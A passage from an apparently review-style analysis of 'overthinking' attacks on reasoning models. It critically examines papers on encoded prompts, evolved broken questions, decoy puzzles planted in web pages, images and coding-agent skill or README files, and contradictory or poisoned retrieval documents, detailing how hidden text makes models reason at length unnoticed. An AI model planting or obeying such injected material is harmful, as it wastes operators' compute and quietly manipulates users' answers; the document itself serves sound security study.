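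*Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) includes this kind of baseline by repeating prompts unchanged. Of all the products recommended in two answers to the same prompt, 50% to 61% appeared in both, compared with only 29% for answers to two paraphrases. The wording therefore accounts for only part of the disagreement between paraphrases.

### Putting parts of the question into code

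*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, AAAI 2026) replaces some of a question's characters with encoded numbers. Computers store each character as a number, such as 100 for the letter d. The attack writes each number in a randomly chosen base from 2 to 36, other than 10. In base 4, for example, 100 becomes 1210, because 1 × 64 + 2 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 0 = 100. A note at the end of the prompt explains how to decode the characters, and a model that follows it does a small calculation for each one before starting on the question.

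The method needs only black-box access and involves no search. The rewritten question keeps all the original information, although a person would find it tedious to recover. Zhu and colleagues argue that a model can dismiss a decoy problem as irrelevant but has to decode text that belongs to the question.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier preprint of the paper which characters they encoded. In programming tasks, they encoded letters in places such as function names and the lines that load libraries. In maths questions, they encoded letters for OpenAI's models but only spaces for the two open-weight models, because encoded letters sometimes confused those models. For each model and benchmark, they also chose what share of the eligible characters to encode, from 10% to 50%. They don't mention using separate questions to choose these settings, so the results may slightly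 overstate how well the attack works.

They tested four models on 60 AIME problems, the 164 tasks in HumanEval, which ask for short Python functions, and 150 tasks from BigCodeBench, which are longer and rely on software libraries. The table gives average output tokens before and after the attack, with the ratio in brackets.

| Benchmark | o3 | o3-mini | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
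| HumanEval | 769 → 2,153 (2.8) | 839 → 2,999 (3.6) | 2,823 → 5,266 (1.9) | 3,413 → 5,535 (1.6) |
| BigCodeBench | 1,590 → 3,355 (2.1) | 1,496 → 4,138 (2.8) | 4,535 → 8,891 (2.0) | 5,290 → 7,739 (1.5) |
| AIME 2024 | 8,571 → 11,798 (1.4) | 6,362 → 9,994 (1.6) | 13,522 → 15,719 (1.2) | 13,051 → 15,461 (1.2) |
| AIME 2025 | 9,992 → 13,630 (1.4) | 6,467 → 10,135 (1.6) | 16,031 → 17,276 (1.1) | 16,164 → 17,970 (1.1) |

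The abstract's figure of over 2.7 times comes from o3 on HumanEval. Response time rose from 17 to 36 seconds. Accuracy was 97.6% (160 of 164 tasks) with and without the attack. At most eight tasks can have switched between passing and failing, so this is fairly strong evidence that the attack preserved the answers, at least in that the code still worked.

Accuracy also changed little on the other programming tests, by between −2.0 and +3.3 points. On AIME it fell in seven of the eight tests, by 2.5 to 5.8 points, and rose by 4.2 in the other. The attack also lengthened output least on AIME, particularly for the two open-weight models, which were tested only with encoded spaces. Some of these small changes in length may be noise, since the preprint and the conference paper report o3 averages of 7,407 and 8,571 tokens on the same unaltered AIME 2024 questions, a gap of 16%.

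The added length comes mostly from the explanatory note, which tells the model to decode, rather than from the code itself. When Zhu and colleagues removed the note from the BigCodeBench tasks, QwQ's output dropped from 8,891 tokens to 5,122. Qwen3's dropped from 7,739 to 5,347, almost the same as its 5,290 on unaltered tasks. They suggest that without the note, the models guessed each damaged word from its context, which is easy for something like a library name with one letter missing. The figures without the note are identical in both versions of the paper, although the figures with it changed, so the two settings probably come from different batches of runs, but this doesn't change the overall finding.

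Zhu and colleagues claim that their attack, ExtendAttack, lengthened output the most on both OpenAI models, but in their own table the decoy attack from Kumar and colleagues lengthened o3-mini's output more. On HumanEval, the decoy took o3-mini to 9,200 tokens, three times as many as ExtendAttack, with accuracy only 1.3 points below normal. However, the decoy failed on o3, which reached only 951 tokens, and it badly damaged the accuracy of the open-weight models. QwQ's accuracy on BigCodeBench, for example, fell from 63.3% to 15.3%.

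The experiments encode the user's question, so they cover an attacker who writes the whole prompt and has little need for a correct answer. Zhu and colleagues say an attacker could also encode parts of a web page that an application reads, where preserving the answer would matter, but they didn't test this.

### Breaking the premises

In *Inducing Overthink*, an ICML paper, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) go further and break the logic of the question. Fan and colleagues had already shown that deleting a premise lengthens reasoning. Wang and colleagues damage questions automatically with a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidates, then combines and alters the best ones to build the next generation.

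A language model first splits each problem into a list of premises and a final question:

x = (P, q), where P = [p₁, p₂, …, pₙ]

The algorithm can then edit the parts separately. It swaps the final questions of two problems, swaps one premise between them, deletes a premise, or adds one from another problem. In the paper's example, a problem about roses in a vase gains a sentence about selling pastries and ends by asking how many pencils and crayons someone has. (The starting problem was already odd, since it has someone throw away four roses from a vase that holds two.)

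The score, or fitness, of a candidate x combines two measurements:

f(x) = α · z₁(x) + (1 − α) · z₂(x)

z₁ comes from the number of tokens in the chain of thought, and z₂ from the number of words that suggest hesitation, such as "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively". The algorithm standardises both by subtracting the generation's average and dividing by its spread, and α sets how much length counts. The best candidates pass unchanged into the next generation, and the algorithm picks the other parents at random, favouring high scores. With ten candidates and five generations, an attack takes about 60 queries.

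This design has two weaknesses. The algorithm scores each candidate relative to its own generation but returns the highest scorer from all generations, so a standout in a weak generation can beat a candidate from a strong one that caused a longer chain. The algorithm also counts hesitation words in the chain, but OpenAI doesn't show the chain, so on o3 it can count only those in the text that OpenAI returns.

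Wang and colleagues say that adding hesitation words makes the search much more effective than using length alone. With α at 0.7, outputs on MATH averaged 18,315 tokens, compared with 6,258 for the length-only search. But in another of their experiments, the length-only search averaged 15,611 tokens on MATH, and adding the hesitation words raised the average only to 22,070. If both experiments used the same model, the two length-only results differ by a factor of 2.5 for no apparent reason, so the benefit of the hesitation words is hard to judge.

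### How much the broken questions lengthened output

The main experiments cover four models and three sets of maths problems: GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain school-level word problems, and MATH. The table gives average output tokens for the unaltered questions and for the final generation, with the ratio in brackets.

| Questions | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-Thinking | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
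| SVAMP | 202 → 3,589 (17.8) | 634 → 5,447 (8.6) | 239 → 3,346 (14.0) | 455 → 594 (1.3) |
| GSM8K | 343 → 4,121 (12.0) | 765 → 4,082 (5.3) | 367 → 1,405 (3.8) | 530 → 987 (1.9) |
| MATH | 355 → 8,817 (24.8) | 3,618 → 13,007 (3.6) | 416 → 1,618 (3.9) | 2,889 → 12,147 (4.2) |

The headline figure of 26.1 is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest response on the altered MATH questions (12,206 tokens) to its longest on the unaltered ones (467). The ratio of the averages is slightly lower, at 24.8. Both ratios depend on a suspiciously low baseline. Fan and colleagues recorded about 3,200 tokens from the same model on intact MATH questions, and Wang and colleagues kept only questions that also appear in Fan and colleagues' collection. Against that baseline, the average output on the altered questions would be 2.8 times as long. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1's baseline on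 MATH was 1,259 tokens.

Their repeated trials are a better guide. The researchers ran the algorithm ten times on each set of problems, with different starting questions. Average output became 8 to 11 times as long, growing from 467 to 5,041 tokens on SVAMP, from 578 to 6,270 on GSM8K, and from 2,445 to 19,828 on MATH. In every trial, average output was longer than on the unaltered questions and on Fan and colleagues' missing-premise questions.

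Deleting a premise by hand produces much of this lengthening. In the main experiments, the evolved questions still drew 1.3 to 5.4 times as much output as the missing-premise ones. Part of that gap comes from selection, since nobody filtered the missing-premise questions by length.

Output limits also affect the largest figures. In a comparison with an older attack, the longest response to an evolved MATH question was 32,768 tokens, which is a power of two and probably the limit. Gu and colleagues point out that when an attack reaches the limit, the reported factor depends largely on the operator's limit and the length of the normal response.

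To test transfer, Wang and colleagues ran the search on Qwen3-14B, a small open-weight model, and sent the resulting questions to the four larger models. Average output was between 1.7 and 9.3 times as long as on unaltered questions. (They print 7.1 for the largest ratio, but their averages of 1,259 and 11,697 tokens give 9.3.) They say that transferred questions produced less output than questions evolved on the target model, but the transferred questions produced more in five of the twelve comparisons. The transfer test is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on tuning to one model, and it avoids the selection problem.

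### Why there is no answer to preserve

Once the roses problem asks about pencils and crayons, none of its premises is relevant to the question, so it has no correct answer, like the missing-premise questions. The condition y\* ≈ y is then meaningless, because y answers a different question. Wang and colleagues accordingly report no accuracy figures, and they state that their edits don't aim to keep the problem coherent. They could have measured how often each model identified the flaw and declined to answer, as Fan and colleagues did.

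An edit can leave the answer unchanged, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence about pastries while keeping the original question, or by deleting a premise that the solution doesn't use. One of the four sample prompts in the paper's appendix appears to be an original GSM8K problem with all its premises and its question. Wang and colleagues don't separate the lengths by type of edit, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from questions that still had an answer. A version of the algorithm that only added premises could test this, and would be much more useful to an attacker who didn't want the user to notice.

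### Keeping the meaning or lengthening the reasoning

At face value, the experiments suggest that an attacker has to give up the question's meaning to get longer output. ExtendAttack kept accuracy close to normal and made output 1.1 to 3.6 times as long, while the genetic algorithm did not preserve the answer and made output 1.3 to 24.8 times as long in the main experiments.

The comparison is weak because the studies used different questions and share only one model, o3. On that model, ExtendAttack's ratios run from 1.4 to 2.8 and the genetic algorithm's from 3.8 to 14.0. But the two attacks added similar numbers of tokens per question, 1,384 to 3,638 for ExtendAttack and 1,038 to 3,107 for the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's ratios are higher because o3 wrote so few tokens on that study's unaltered questions.

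The only direct test of the trade-off comes from Zhu and colleagues, who varied the share of encoded characters on BigCodeBench for the two open-weight models. Output grew until about half of the eligible characters were encoded and then levelled off, while accuracy tended to fall throughout. They recommend encoding 40% to 60%, yet the preprint lists 10% as the setting for these models in the main experiments on that benchmark. Perhaps accuracy fell too far at higher shares for them to want to report the result as a success.

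Damaging a question doesn't by itself lengthen the response. Removing ExtendAttack's note made the questions harder to interpret and the responses shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 380 tokens on SVAMP questions with a missing premise, compared with 455 on intact ones. Damage can also lower accuracy, with no planned benefit to the attacker. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), filler text did little harm, but keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 14.7 points when it reasoned before answering, about 1.6 times the loss with reasoning switched off.

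POT made reasoning several times as long while leaving the question's meaning intact, so lengthening the chain does not always require damaging the question. Both POT and ExtendAttack tell the model to do extra work, either examining the question again or decoding it. A plain paraphrase gives no such instruction, so if the instruction is what lengthens the chain, paraphrasing should have little effect. The near-zero median for paraphrased reasoning fits this prediction, but it was measured on a model's own earlier text, not on a user's question.

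## Experiments that place extra problems in documents the model reads

OverThink, the decoy attack from Kumar and colleagues, has four steps. The attacker chooses a decoy problem, improves it, gives the model a reason to solve it without showing the solution, and inserts the problem into a page that the application reads.

### Choosing and improving the decoy

Few changes to a page make a model reason for longer, so Kumar and colleagues started from puzzles that take many tokens to solve. They chose Sudokus and Markov decision processes, which took the most tokens in their comparison of problem types.

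They also tested two methods that don't insert a puzzle. For these they used five factual questions from the FreshQA dataset, paired with Wikipedia pages. Rewording the input to make it vaguer shortened o1's reasoning to 0.78 times its normal length, and an automatic prompt optimiser called TextGrad shortened it to 0.63 times. Accuracy fell to 60% in both cases. The rewording test is a small exception to the lack of paraphrase experiments noted earlier, though five questions are too few to settle much.

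Two puzzles of the same type can take very different numbers of tokens, so the next step is a search for better variants. Kumar and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler facing a row of slot machines (the arms) has to divide a limited number of plays between machines that have paid well and machines not yet tried. In the attack, each variant of the puzzle is an arm, each call to the model is a play, and the payoff depends on the number of reasoning tokens. The score of a variant d is

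Q(d) = E[ log R(q̂, d + ẑ) ]

Here q̂ and ẑ are a stand-in question and page, d + ẑ is the page with the puzzle added, and R is the number of reasoning tokens. The logarithm keeps a single very long run from dominating the average. Suppose one puzzle takes 5,000 tokens in four runs and 40,000 in a fifth, while another takes 8,000 every time. The plain averages are 12,000 and 8,000, but the steady puzzle has the higher log score. An attacker who only wants to raise the bill would prefer the erratic puzzle, so the log score is a more reliable measurement but can favor a less damaging puzzle.

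The search, called ICL-Evolve, scores a starting set of puzzles by running each one several times. In every round it selects puzzles from the highest score down until their combined share of the total score reaches a threshold, then draws a few of them at random. A language model sees those examples with their scores and writes new variants. To stop it from writing near-copies, the model must also estimate how probable each variant is, and only those below 0.2 are accepted. The new variants are scored the same way and join the pool.

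The printed algorithm is less like a bandit method than the description suggests, because it never measures an old puzzle again. Its scores are logarithmic, so a puzzle that takes 10,000 tokens scores only 8% higher than one that takes 5,000. Selection therefore depends mostly on the threshold. In tests on o3-mini, the search was most stable with two to four examples and a threshold between 0.2 and 0.6.

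On o1, a general template that Kumar and colleagues wrote without the search made reasoning 9.7 times as long. Starting the search from that template raised this to 18.1 times, nearly double. Without the template, the search made reasoning only 1.47 times as long.

### Giving the model a reason to solve it

A bare puzzle on the page made o1 reason for 6.6 times as long, but the attack was easy to notice. The visible answer grew from 221 tokens to 1,008, accuracy fell to 40%, and contextual correctness fell to 50%. Telling the model to solve the puzzle without mentioning it doesn't work well either because, according to Kumar and colleagues, models tend to ignore the puzzle when the page gives no reason for leaving it out of the answer.

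In one attack, the puzzle's result decides a small detail of the answer, such as whether a particular word appears in it. A short invented story gives a reason for this. The model then has to solve the puzzle to write its answer, but the answer doesn't state the puzzle's solution.

The wording of the inserted story affects whether the attack works. Kumar and colleagues compared three versions on a murder mystery. With one, the model described the request as unusual and solved the mystery from its text alone. Another required so much calculation that the model skipped most of it and assumed a result. With the third, which worked, the model wrote that the prompt was strange but did the whole calculation.

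The altered document can still leave a small trace in the answer. Kumar and colleagues uploaded an altered document about Mars landings to ChatGPT and asked who had landed there first. The chatbot correctly replied that nobody had, but it included the word "true" for no apparent reason. It took 93 seconds, compared with 11 seconds for the clean document. A stray word doesn't necessarily lower the score for contextual correctness, which falls only when the answer contains claims about the decoy. A careful reader might notice the word, but few would guess why it was there.

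### General and page-specific insertion

An attacker can paste one general puzzle template into any page or tailor the puzzle to a particular page. A tailored attack ties the facts needed for most questions to the puzzle's solution, so a filter that removes the puzzle may remove those facts too. Tailoring requires knowing the page and takes more work, so it makes sense mainly for pages that many applications read.

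The table gives average reasoning tokens on five FreshQA questions, with the amplification factor in brackets. Two of the factors that Kumar and colleagues print for DeepSeek-R1 (4.8 and 5.9) don't match their token counts, so the table gives recalculated values instead.

| Inserted text | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 751 | 711 |
| Page-specific | 1,711 (2.3) | 1,868 (2.6) |
| General | 7,313 (9.7) | 2,872 (4.0) |
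| Page-specific, after the search | 5,850 (7.8) | 6,980 (9.8) |
| General, after the search | 13,555 (18.1) | 7,489 (10.5) |

The general template worked better in every pairing, even though it takes less work and the attacker doesn't need to know the question. All of o1's answers stayed correct, while DeepSeek-R1 got one question out of five wrong in three of the four attacks. With so few questions, the order of the rows is more reliable than the exact factors.

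### The nine-model test

For the larger test, Kumar and colleagues used the general template without the search, which would have cost too much at this scale. They took 100 questions from FreshQA, 100 from SQuAD (questions about short Wikipedia passages) and 150 from MuSR. In MuSR, the model reads an invented story of several hundred words and has to name a murderer, work out where someone would look for an object, or assign people to teams. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens and the factors as printed.

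| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 → 7,150 (13) | 160 → 7,440 (46) | 6 to 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 → 3,190 (6) | 220 → 4,450 (20) | 1 to 2 |
| o3-mini | 560 → 2,180 (4) | 140 → 4,900 (35) | 5 to 8 |
| o4-mini | 390 → 3,680 (9) | 100 → 3,310 (36) | 5 to 12 |
| GPT-5 | 560 → 3,610 (6) | 150 → 2,940 (20) | 5 to 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 → 5,820 (13) | 160 → 6,120 (39) | 3 to 6 |
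| Claude 3.7 | 340 → 1,710 (5) | 140 → 2,870 (20) | 3 |
| Grok | 960 → 10,590 (11) | 430 → 11,730 (27) | 7 to 11 |
| Mistral | 1,050 → 3,600 (3) | 260 → 3,490 (13) | 3 to 5 |

The source reverses o4-mini's two unattacked counts, which contradicts the factors it reports, so the table lists them in the corrected order. Claude 3.7's token counts for two of the MuSR tasks are identical, probably because of a copying error.

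The headline factor of 46 comes from o1 on SQuAD, where the model normally uses only 160 reasoning tokens. Under attack, o1 used between 7,150 and 7,710 tokens on all five kinds of question, so the decoy added nearly the same number each time. SQuAD passages are also so short that the planted text made up about two-thirds of what the model read. FreshQA's Wikipedia text, at about 7,000 tokens per question, is closer to an ordinary web page, and o1's factor there was 13.

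DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest increase, from 440 to 600 tokens on the team problems. On all three MuSR tasks, its reasoning under attack averaged between 600 and 710 tokens, far fewer than on SQuAD, so it probably skipped the puzzle most of the time. On FreshQA, Mistral had the smallest proportional increase.

Grok's high counts may not be comparable with the other models' counts. The attack added about 330 tokens of input for most models, but nearly 4,700 for Grok on the murder mysteries. Either Grok received a longer text or its provider counts input differently.

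Contextual correctness was 100% in most tests and never fell below 93%, the score for DeepSeek-R1 on the murder mysteries. Accuracy fell more than Kumar and colleagues suggest. It fell in 30 of the 45 comparisons, rose in nine, and dropped by about two points on average. The largest changes were a 14-point fall for Claude 3.7 on the murder mysteries and a 10-point rise for DeepSeek-R1 on the object problems. Each MuSR task probably had 50 questions, so one question is worth two points and many of these changes are small. But chance alone would rarely produce so many more falls than rises. The attack seems to lower accuracy slightly, though an individual user would be unlikely to notice.

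### Transfer between models

Kumar and colleagues also tuned decoys on one model and tried them on two others. Each row of the table shows the model used for the search, and each column shows the model under attack.

| Tuned on | o1 | o1-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 18.1 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| o1-mini | 2.9 | 16.8 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

In tests on five questions, every decoy worked on every model, but the strength of the effect varied. The decoy tuned on o1 worked better on DeepSeek-R1 than the one tuned on DeepSeek-R1 itself, while the decoy tuned on o1-mini lost most of its effect on o1.

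The nine-model test is stronger evidence that the attack transfers between models. Kumar and colleagues chose their puzzle types by testing them on o1, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Seven of the nine models played no part in that choice, yet all seven reasoned for several times as long. Any model that tries to solve a Sudoku has to reason at length, whereas the ten-token suffixes from the gradient search exploited quirks of particular models.

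### Images

An attacker can also add distracting material to an image, such as a changed art style, labels in several languages, or comparisons with unrelated objects. Kumar and colleagues call these additions decoy visuals. They built a set of 30 images of everyday things such as fruit, animals and cars, half plain and half with decoys. The decoys made reasoning 1.5 to 2.7 times as long.

In one example, a user shows GPT-5 a picture and asks what to know about an apple. GPT-5 used 576 reasoning tokens with the original photograph and between 1,024 and 1,664 with four altered versions. For a cat, the count rose from 704 to between 1,088 and 1,408.

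The effect is much weaker than with text, so chance variation between runs could explain more of it. The answers also changed. GPT-5 focused on cat care when shown a plain photograph of a cat, but repeated the facts when shown a poster full of them. Most of these images are closer to a long document than to a Sudoku, because they give the model more to look at and describe but no separate problem to solve.

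### Whether newer models are more vulnerable

Kumar and colleagues compare how many reasoning tokens models of different generations use under attack on FreshQA. GPT-5 used 3,600 and the older o3-mini used 2,180. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, used 3,900 and Claude 3.7 used 1,710. They put the ratio between GPT-5 and o3-mini at 1.3, but these counts give about 1.65.

A higher token count doesn't by itself mean that a model is more vulnerable. GPT-5 and o3-mini both used about 560 tokens on the unaltered questions, so GPT-5 reacted more strongly in this test. On SQuAD, however, GPT-5 used 2,940 tokens and o3-mini used 4,900. GPT-5 is also a full-size model and o3-mini a small one, so the difference may have nothing to do with the models' ages.

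The text doesn't report how many reasoning tokens Claude Fable 5 uses on unaltered questions. The attack made its reasoning about 11 times as long if it normally uses 340 tokens, as Claude 3.7 does, but 2.3 times as long if it normally uses 1,700, which would be less than half the factor for Claude 3.7.

Even with a baseline, factors and token counts can rank the same tests differently. Kumar and colleagues attacked o1 at three effort settings, and it used 4,940 tokens at low effort, 7,313 at medium and 10,176 at high. The increase over the baseline was largest at low effort, a factor of 14.3, because o1's normal reasoning was shortest there.

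An average also doesn't show how often the model attempts the puzzle. Suppose one model solves it every time in 3,000 tokens, and another solves it half the time in 8,000 and otherwise ignores it. The second wastes more tokens on average (4,000), but the first is distracted more often. Where the chain of thought is visible, researchers could tell these cases apart by counting how often each model works on the puzzle.

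### Planting contradictions

A document that contradicts itself can also slow a model down. *CODE*, a paper from January 2026, uses this effect to attack retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A RAG system converts the user's question and each document in its collection into lists of numbers. It fetches the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's, and the model reads them together with the question.

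The attacker adds one passage to the collection for each target question. Three language-model agents write it:

- The Contradiction Architect plans three statements that give different numbers as the answer, each with a plausible justification. It also plans a note from some apparent authority about how many of the statements are true.
- The Conflict Weaver turns the plan into a fluent passage, keeping the names and wording of the question so that the system will fetch it.
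- The Style Adapter rewrites the parts that don't carry the contradiction, sends each version to the target model, and keeps the one that draws the most reasoning.

Suppose the question is how many stations a railway line has, and the answer is 12. The passage might give counts of 12, 11 and 9, each under a different counting rule, and say that exactly two are correct, while its evidence supports only one. The claim and the evidence contradict each other, so a model that tries to reconcile them keeps rechecking both. The broken questions described earlier work in a similar way, but here the user's question is unchanged.

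The researchers tested five commercial models on 400 questions with numerical answers, 200 each from HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Both sets require the model to combine facts from several documents. The table gives average reasoning tokens, with the amplification factor in brackets.

| Model | HotpotQA | Accuracy | MuSiQue | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 (20.9) | 50% → 75% | 638 → 8,721 (13.7) | 35% → 69% |
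| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 (6.9) | 57% → 72% | 2,274 → 12,525 (5.5) | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 (24.7) | 54% → 78% | 3,270 → 70,575 (21.6) | 39% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 (10.4) | 50% → 62% | 1,276 → 10,275 (8.1) | 41% → 56% |
| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 (7.5) | 72% → 81% | 970 → 5,164 (5.3) | 51% → 70% |

Contradiction was very effective at lengthening reasoning, including in models that already reasoned for thousands of tokens. The paper also reports factors of up to 43, which are averages of the factors for each question. Questions with very short normal chains weigh heavily in these averages.

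The attack raised accuracy by 9 to 34 points because the planted passage always contains the reference answer along with two wrong numbers. The paper's claim that the attack doesn't degrade accuracy is therefore true but incomplete. On MuSiQue, at least 34% of DeepSeek-R1's answers must have changed, so the attack doesn't meet the condition that answers stay the same. The attacker must also know the correct answer to each question in advance.

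The Style Adapter can penalize versions that lead to a wrong answer, but the researchers set this penalty to zero for most models, so the search mostly ignored accuracy. If the reported counts come from the search rather than fresh runs, selection will have inflated them somewhat. This inflation can't explain most of the increase, because the passages already caused several times the normal amount of reasoning before the Style Adapter changed them. Adding a fourth statement raised DeepSeek-V3.2's count from 7,446 to 8,460 tokens but lowered its accuracy from 89% to 82%.

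### Poisoning a collection of documents

A planted document has no effect unless the system retrieves it. In *Inference Cost Attacks for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) also optimise their attack for retrieval and measure whether the documents are retrieved. They call the attack RA-ICA, short for "retrieval-augmented inference cost attack".

Their attacker can publish documents, question the system, see which sources it cites, and read how many tokens it used. A small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, produces the planted documents, either by rewriting one that the system already fetches for the question or by writing a new one. The researchers tried three strategies with each method. The document can contain a decoy problem, contradict the facts behind the correct answer, or be written from an open-ended instruction that states the attacker's goals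 and lets the model choose how to meet them.

They then train the writer by reinforcement learning. The reward for a document is

R = r_ret · (r_pur + 0.3) · T\*/T

r_ret is 1 if the system fetches the document and 0 if it doesn't, so a document that the system never fetches earns nothing. r_pur is worth half a point if the answer stays the same and another half if the response shows no sign of manipulation. T\*/T is the number of output tokens under attack divided by the normal number.

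Under this reward, a long enough output can make up for a spoiled answer. A document that fails both stealth conditions but makes the output 25 times as long scores 7.5, while one that satisfies both and makes the output five times as long scores 6.5.

Each training step produces only three documents. If all three are poor, the best of them would still look good by comparison. The researchers therefore also compare each new document with the three best from earlier steps.

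The experiments used 100 questions from each of three sets, with a retriever that fetches five documents per question. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the strongest results came from newly written documents that contradict the facts. The percentages below are shares of all 100 questions, and the token multiple is an average over the same 100. If the system didn't fetch the document for a question, that question counts as 1 in the average.

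| Model | Fetched | Fetched, answer kept | Fetched, no visible trace | Token multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85% | 64% | 21% | 13.1 |
| Qwen-turbo | 92% | 77% | 57% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% | 58% | 43% | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 44% | 29% | 1.9 |

No single model matches the abstract's claim that token use rises "up to 13.12 times with an over 90% success rate" without harming answers. The factor of 13.1 comes from GPT-5, where the system fetched the document 85% of the time. The other three models had factors of 2.5 or less. On GPT-5, about a quarter of the answers changed when the system fetched the document, and about three-quarters of the responses showed signs of manipulation.

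The open-ended strategy gave a better balance on GPT-5. It made output 7.6 times as long on average, did not change the answer on 77% of the questions, and left no visible trace on 68%. On the other three models, output was only 1.0 to 1.2 times its normal length.

Both this attack and *CODE* plant contradictions and use the same public retriever, Contriever, but their results for DeepSeek-R1 differ by a factor of about ten. *CODE* picks questions with numerical answers, adds the impossible note about which statements are true, and searches for a strong passage for each question separately. It also counts reasoning tokens, whereas Liu, Ning and colleagues count all output tokens. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap.

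### What the attacks assume about retrieval

These experiments show that a model may work on problems it finds in text supplied only as reference material. All nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested did so at least some of the time. Strangers can therefore affect the reasoning costs of an application that reads web pages, even if all its users are honest. Gu and colleagues treat retrieved text as a way to deliver an attack, separate from the weakness that makes a model slow. On this view, a puzzle or contradiction that lengthens reasoning when placed in a prompt may also do so in a document, but only if the document reaches the model.

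Kumar and colleagues mostly assume that the decoy reaches the model, since they insert it directly into the text the model receives. This is reasonable if the attacker edits a page that applications already fetch and the system passes the whole page to the model. But many systems cut documents into pieces and pass on only those most similar to the question. A puzzle about Markov decision processes doesn't resemble a question about Mars, so such a system might leave it out.

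Liu, Ning and colleagues tested decoys of this kind in their own setup, with Qwen-turbo as the model. The system fetched the general decoy for 3% of the Natural Questions, 42% of the HotpotQA questions, and none of those from MS MARCO, a set of questions from a search engine. It fetched the decoys improved by a search less often on the first two sets, at 1% and 14%, and for 2% of the MS MARCO questions. Token use rose by at most 29%. They were testing a competitor's method in a setting it wasn't designed for, but the result shows how much OverThink's effect depends on the system fetching the decoy page.

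The two contradiction attacks solve this problem by writing each document for one question. In the *CODE* experiments, the system fetched the planted passage every time. With the trained documents from Liu, Ning and colleagues, it did so nearly as often on HotpotQA for most strategies, but only 27% to 79% of the time on MS MARCO. They argue that one poisoned document can affect many users, yet each of their documents targets a single question. Neither study tests how often the system would fetch the same document for differently worded questions on the same topic.

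Both also assume that the attacker can see how many tokens the system uses. A developer who calls a model through an API sees that number, but someone using another company's chatbot usually doesn't. The attacker could time the responses instead, or tune the document on a copy of the system.

Contriever ranks documents only by how similar their content is to the question. A commercial search engine also considers things like a site's reputation, so a new page has more trouble reaching the top results, and an established page that anyone can edit is more valuable to an attacker. In the ChatGPT test, Kumar and colleagues uploaded the altered file themselves. These results therefore don't measure how often a live search tool would pick up a planted page.

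## Tests on coding agents, robots and shared servers

An agent repeatedly calls the model, carries out an action such as opening a file, and adds the result to the conversation. Text planted in one file can add more computation than a single long chain of thought would, because the agent may write extra programs, take extra steps, and send the growing conversation back to the model each time. A test of an agent therefore has to count all the output and time the whole task. On a shared server, researchers also have to measure how fast the server handles other users' requests.

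### Coding agents

Kumar and colleagues hid decoy problems in material that coding agents read while they work. They wrote 90 small programming tasks, mostly Python applications such as a blackjack game, and 90 altered versions. A third of the altered tasks had the decoy in the README file (the introduction to a code project), a third in the code, and a third in a skill file, which holds instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. The decoy was usually a Markov decision process. As in the document attack, its solution determined a minor detail of the output, such as a colour or shape in the finished program. The researchers tuned the planted text once, on a substitute model and document, and reused it for every task.

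The tests covered OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the open-source agent OpenCode running Kimi K2.6. The table gives their token counts, with the ratio to the counts on the unaltered tasks in brackets.

| Agent | Altered file | Output tokens | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | none | 2,657 | 186 |
| Codex | README | 8,955 (3.4) | 729 (3.9) |
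| Codex | code | 7,471 (2.8) | 752 (4.0) |
| Codex | skill | 9,929 (3.7) | 795 (4.3) |
| Claude Code | none | 2,495 | 225 |
| Claude Code | README | 6,464 (2.6) | 319 (1.4) |
| Claude Code | code | 5,314 (2.1) | 253 (1.1) |
| Claude Code | skill | 10,545 (4.2) | 622 (2.8) |
| OpenCode | none | 182 | 722 |
| OpenCode | README | 403 (2.2) | 8,716 (12.1) |
| OpenCode | code | 1,398 (7.7) | 7,269 (10.1) |
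| OpenCode | skill | 389 (2.1) | 9,175 (12.7) |

Counting only reasoning tokens is misleading for the first two agents. Kumar and colleagues call the increase in Claude Code's reasoning tokens negligible for README and code files, but its output more than doubled in both cases. The agents sometimes wrote a separate program to solve the decoy instead of working through it in the chain of thought, and the developer pays for the text of that program too.

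With an altered skill file, the three agents wasted similar numbers of tokens. The two columns add up to about 7,900 extra tokens for Codex, 8,400 for Claude Code and 8,700 for OpenCode. The output counts for Codex and Claude Code may already include the reasoning, but there is too little reasoning for this to change the totals much. OpenCode's ratio is much higher mainly because it produced only about 900 tokens on the unaltered tasks. Claude Code wasted fewer tokens than the others on README and code files, so it may have some resistance there. Each agent ran a different model, so the test can't separate the effect of the agent's software from that of the model.

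Every agent passed all three unit tests (small automatic checks that a program does what it should) on every task, with and without the attack. These results are good evidence that the programs still worked, but the tests wouldn't detect a changed colour or a leftover script. A developer who found an unexplained program for solving Markov decision processes in a blackjack project might well become suspicious.

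The results table doesn't include input tokens or running time, so the total tokens and time added by the extra steps are unknown. The abstract mentions a 17-fold increase for coding agents, but the largest increase in the table is 12.7-fold. In a single example, reasoning on the blackjack task rose from 215 tokens to 9,693, a factor of 45.

### Sending an agent to the attacker's page

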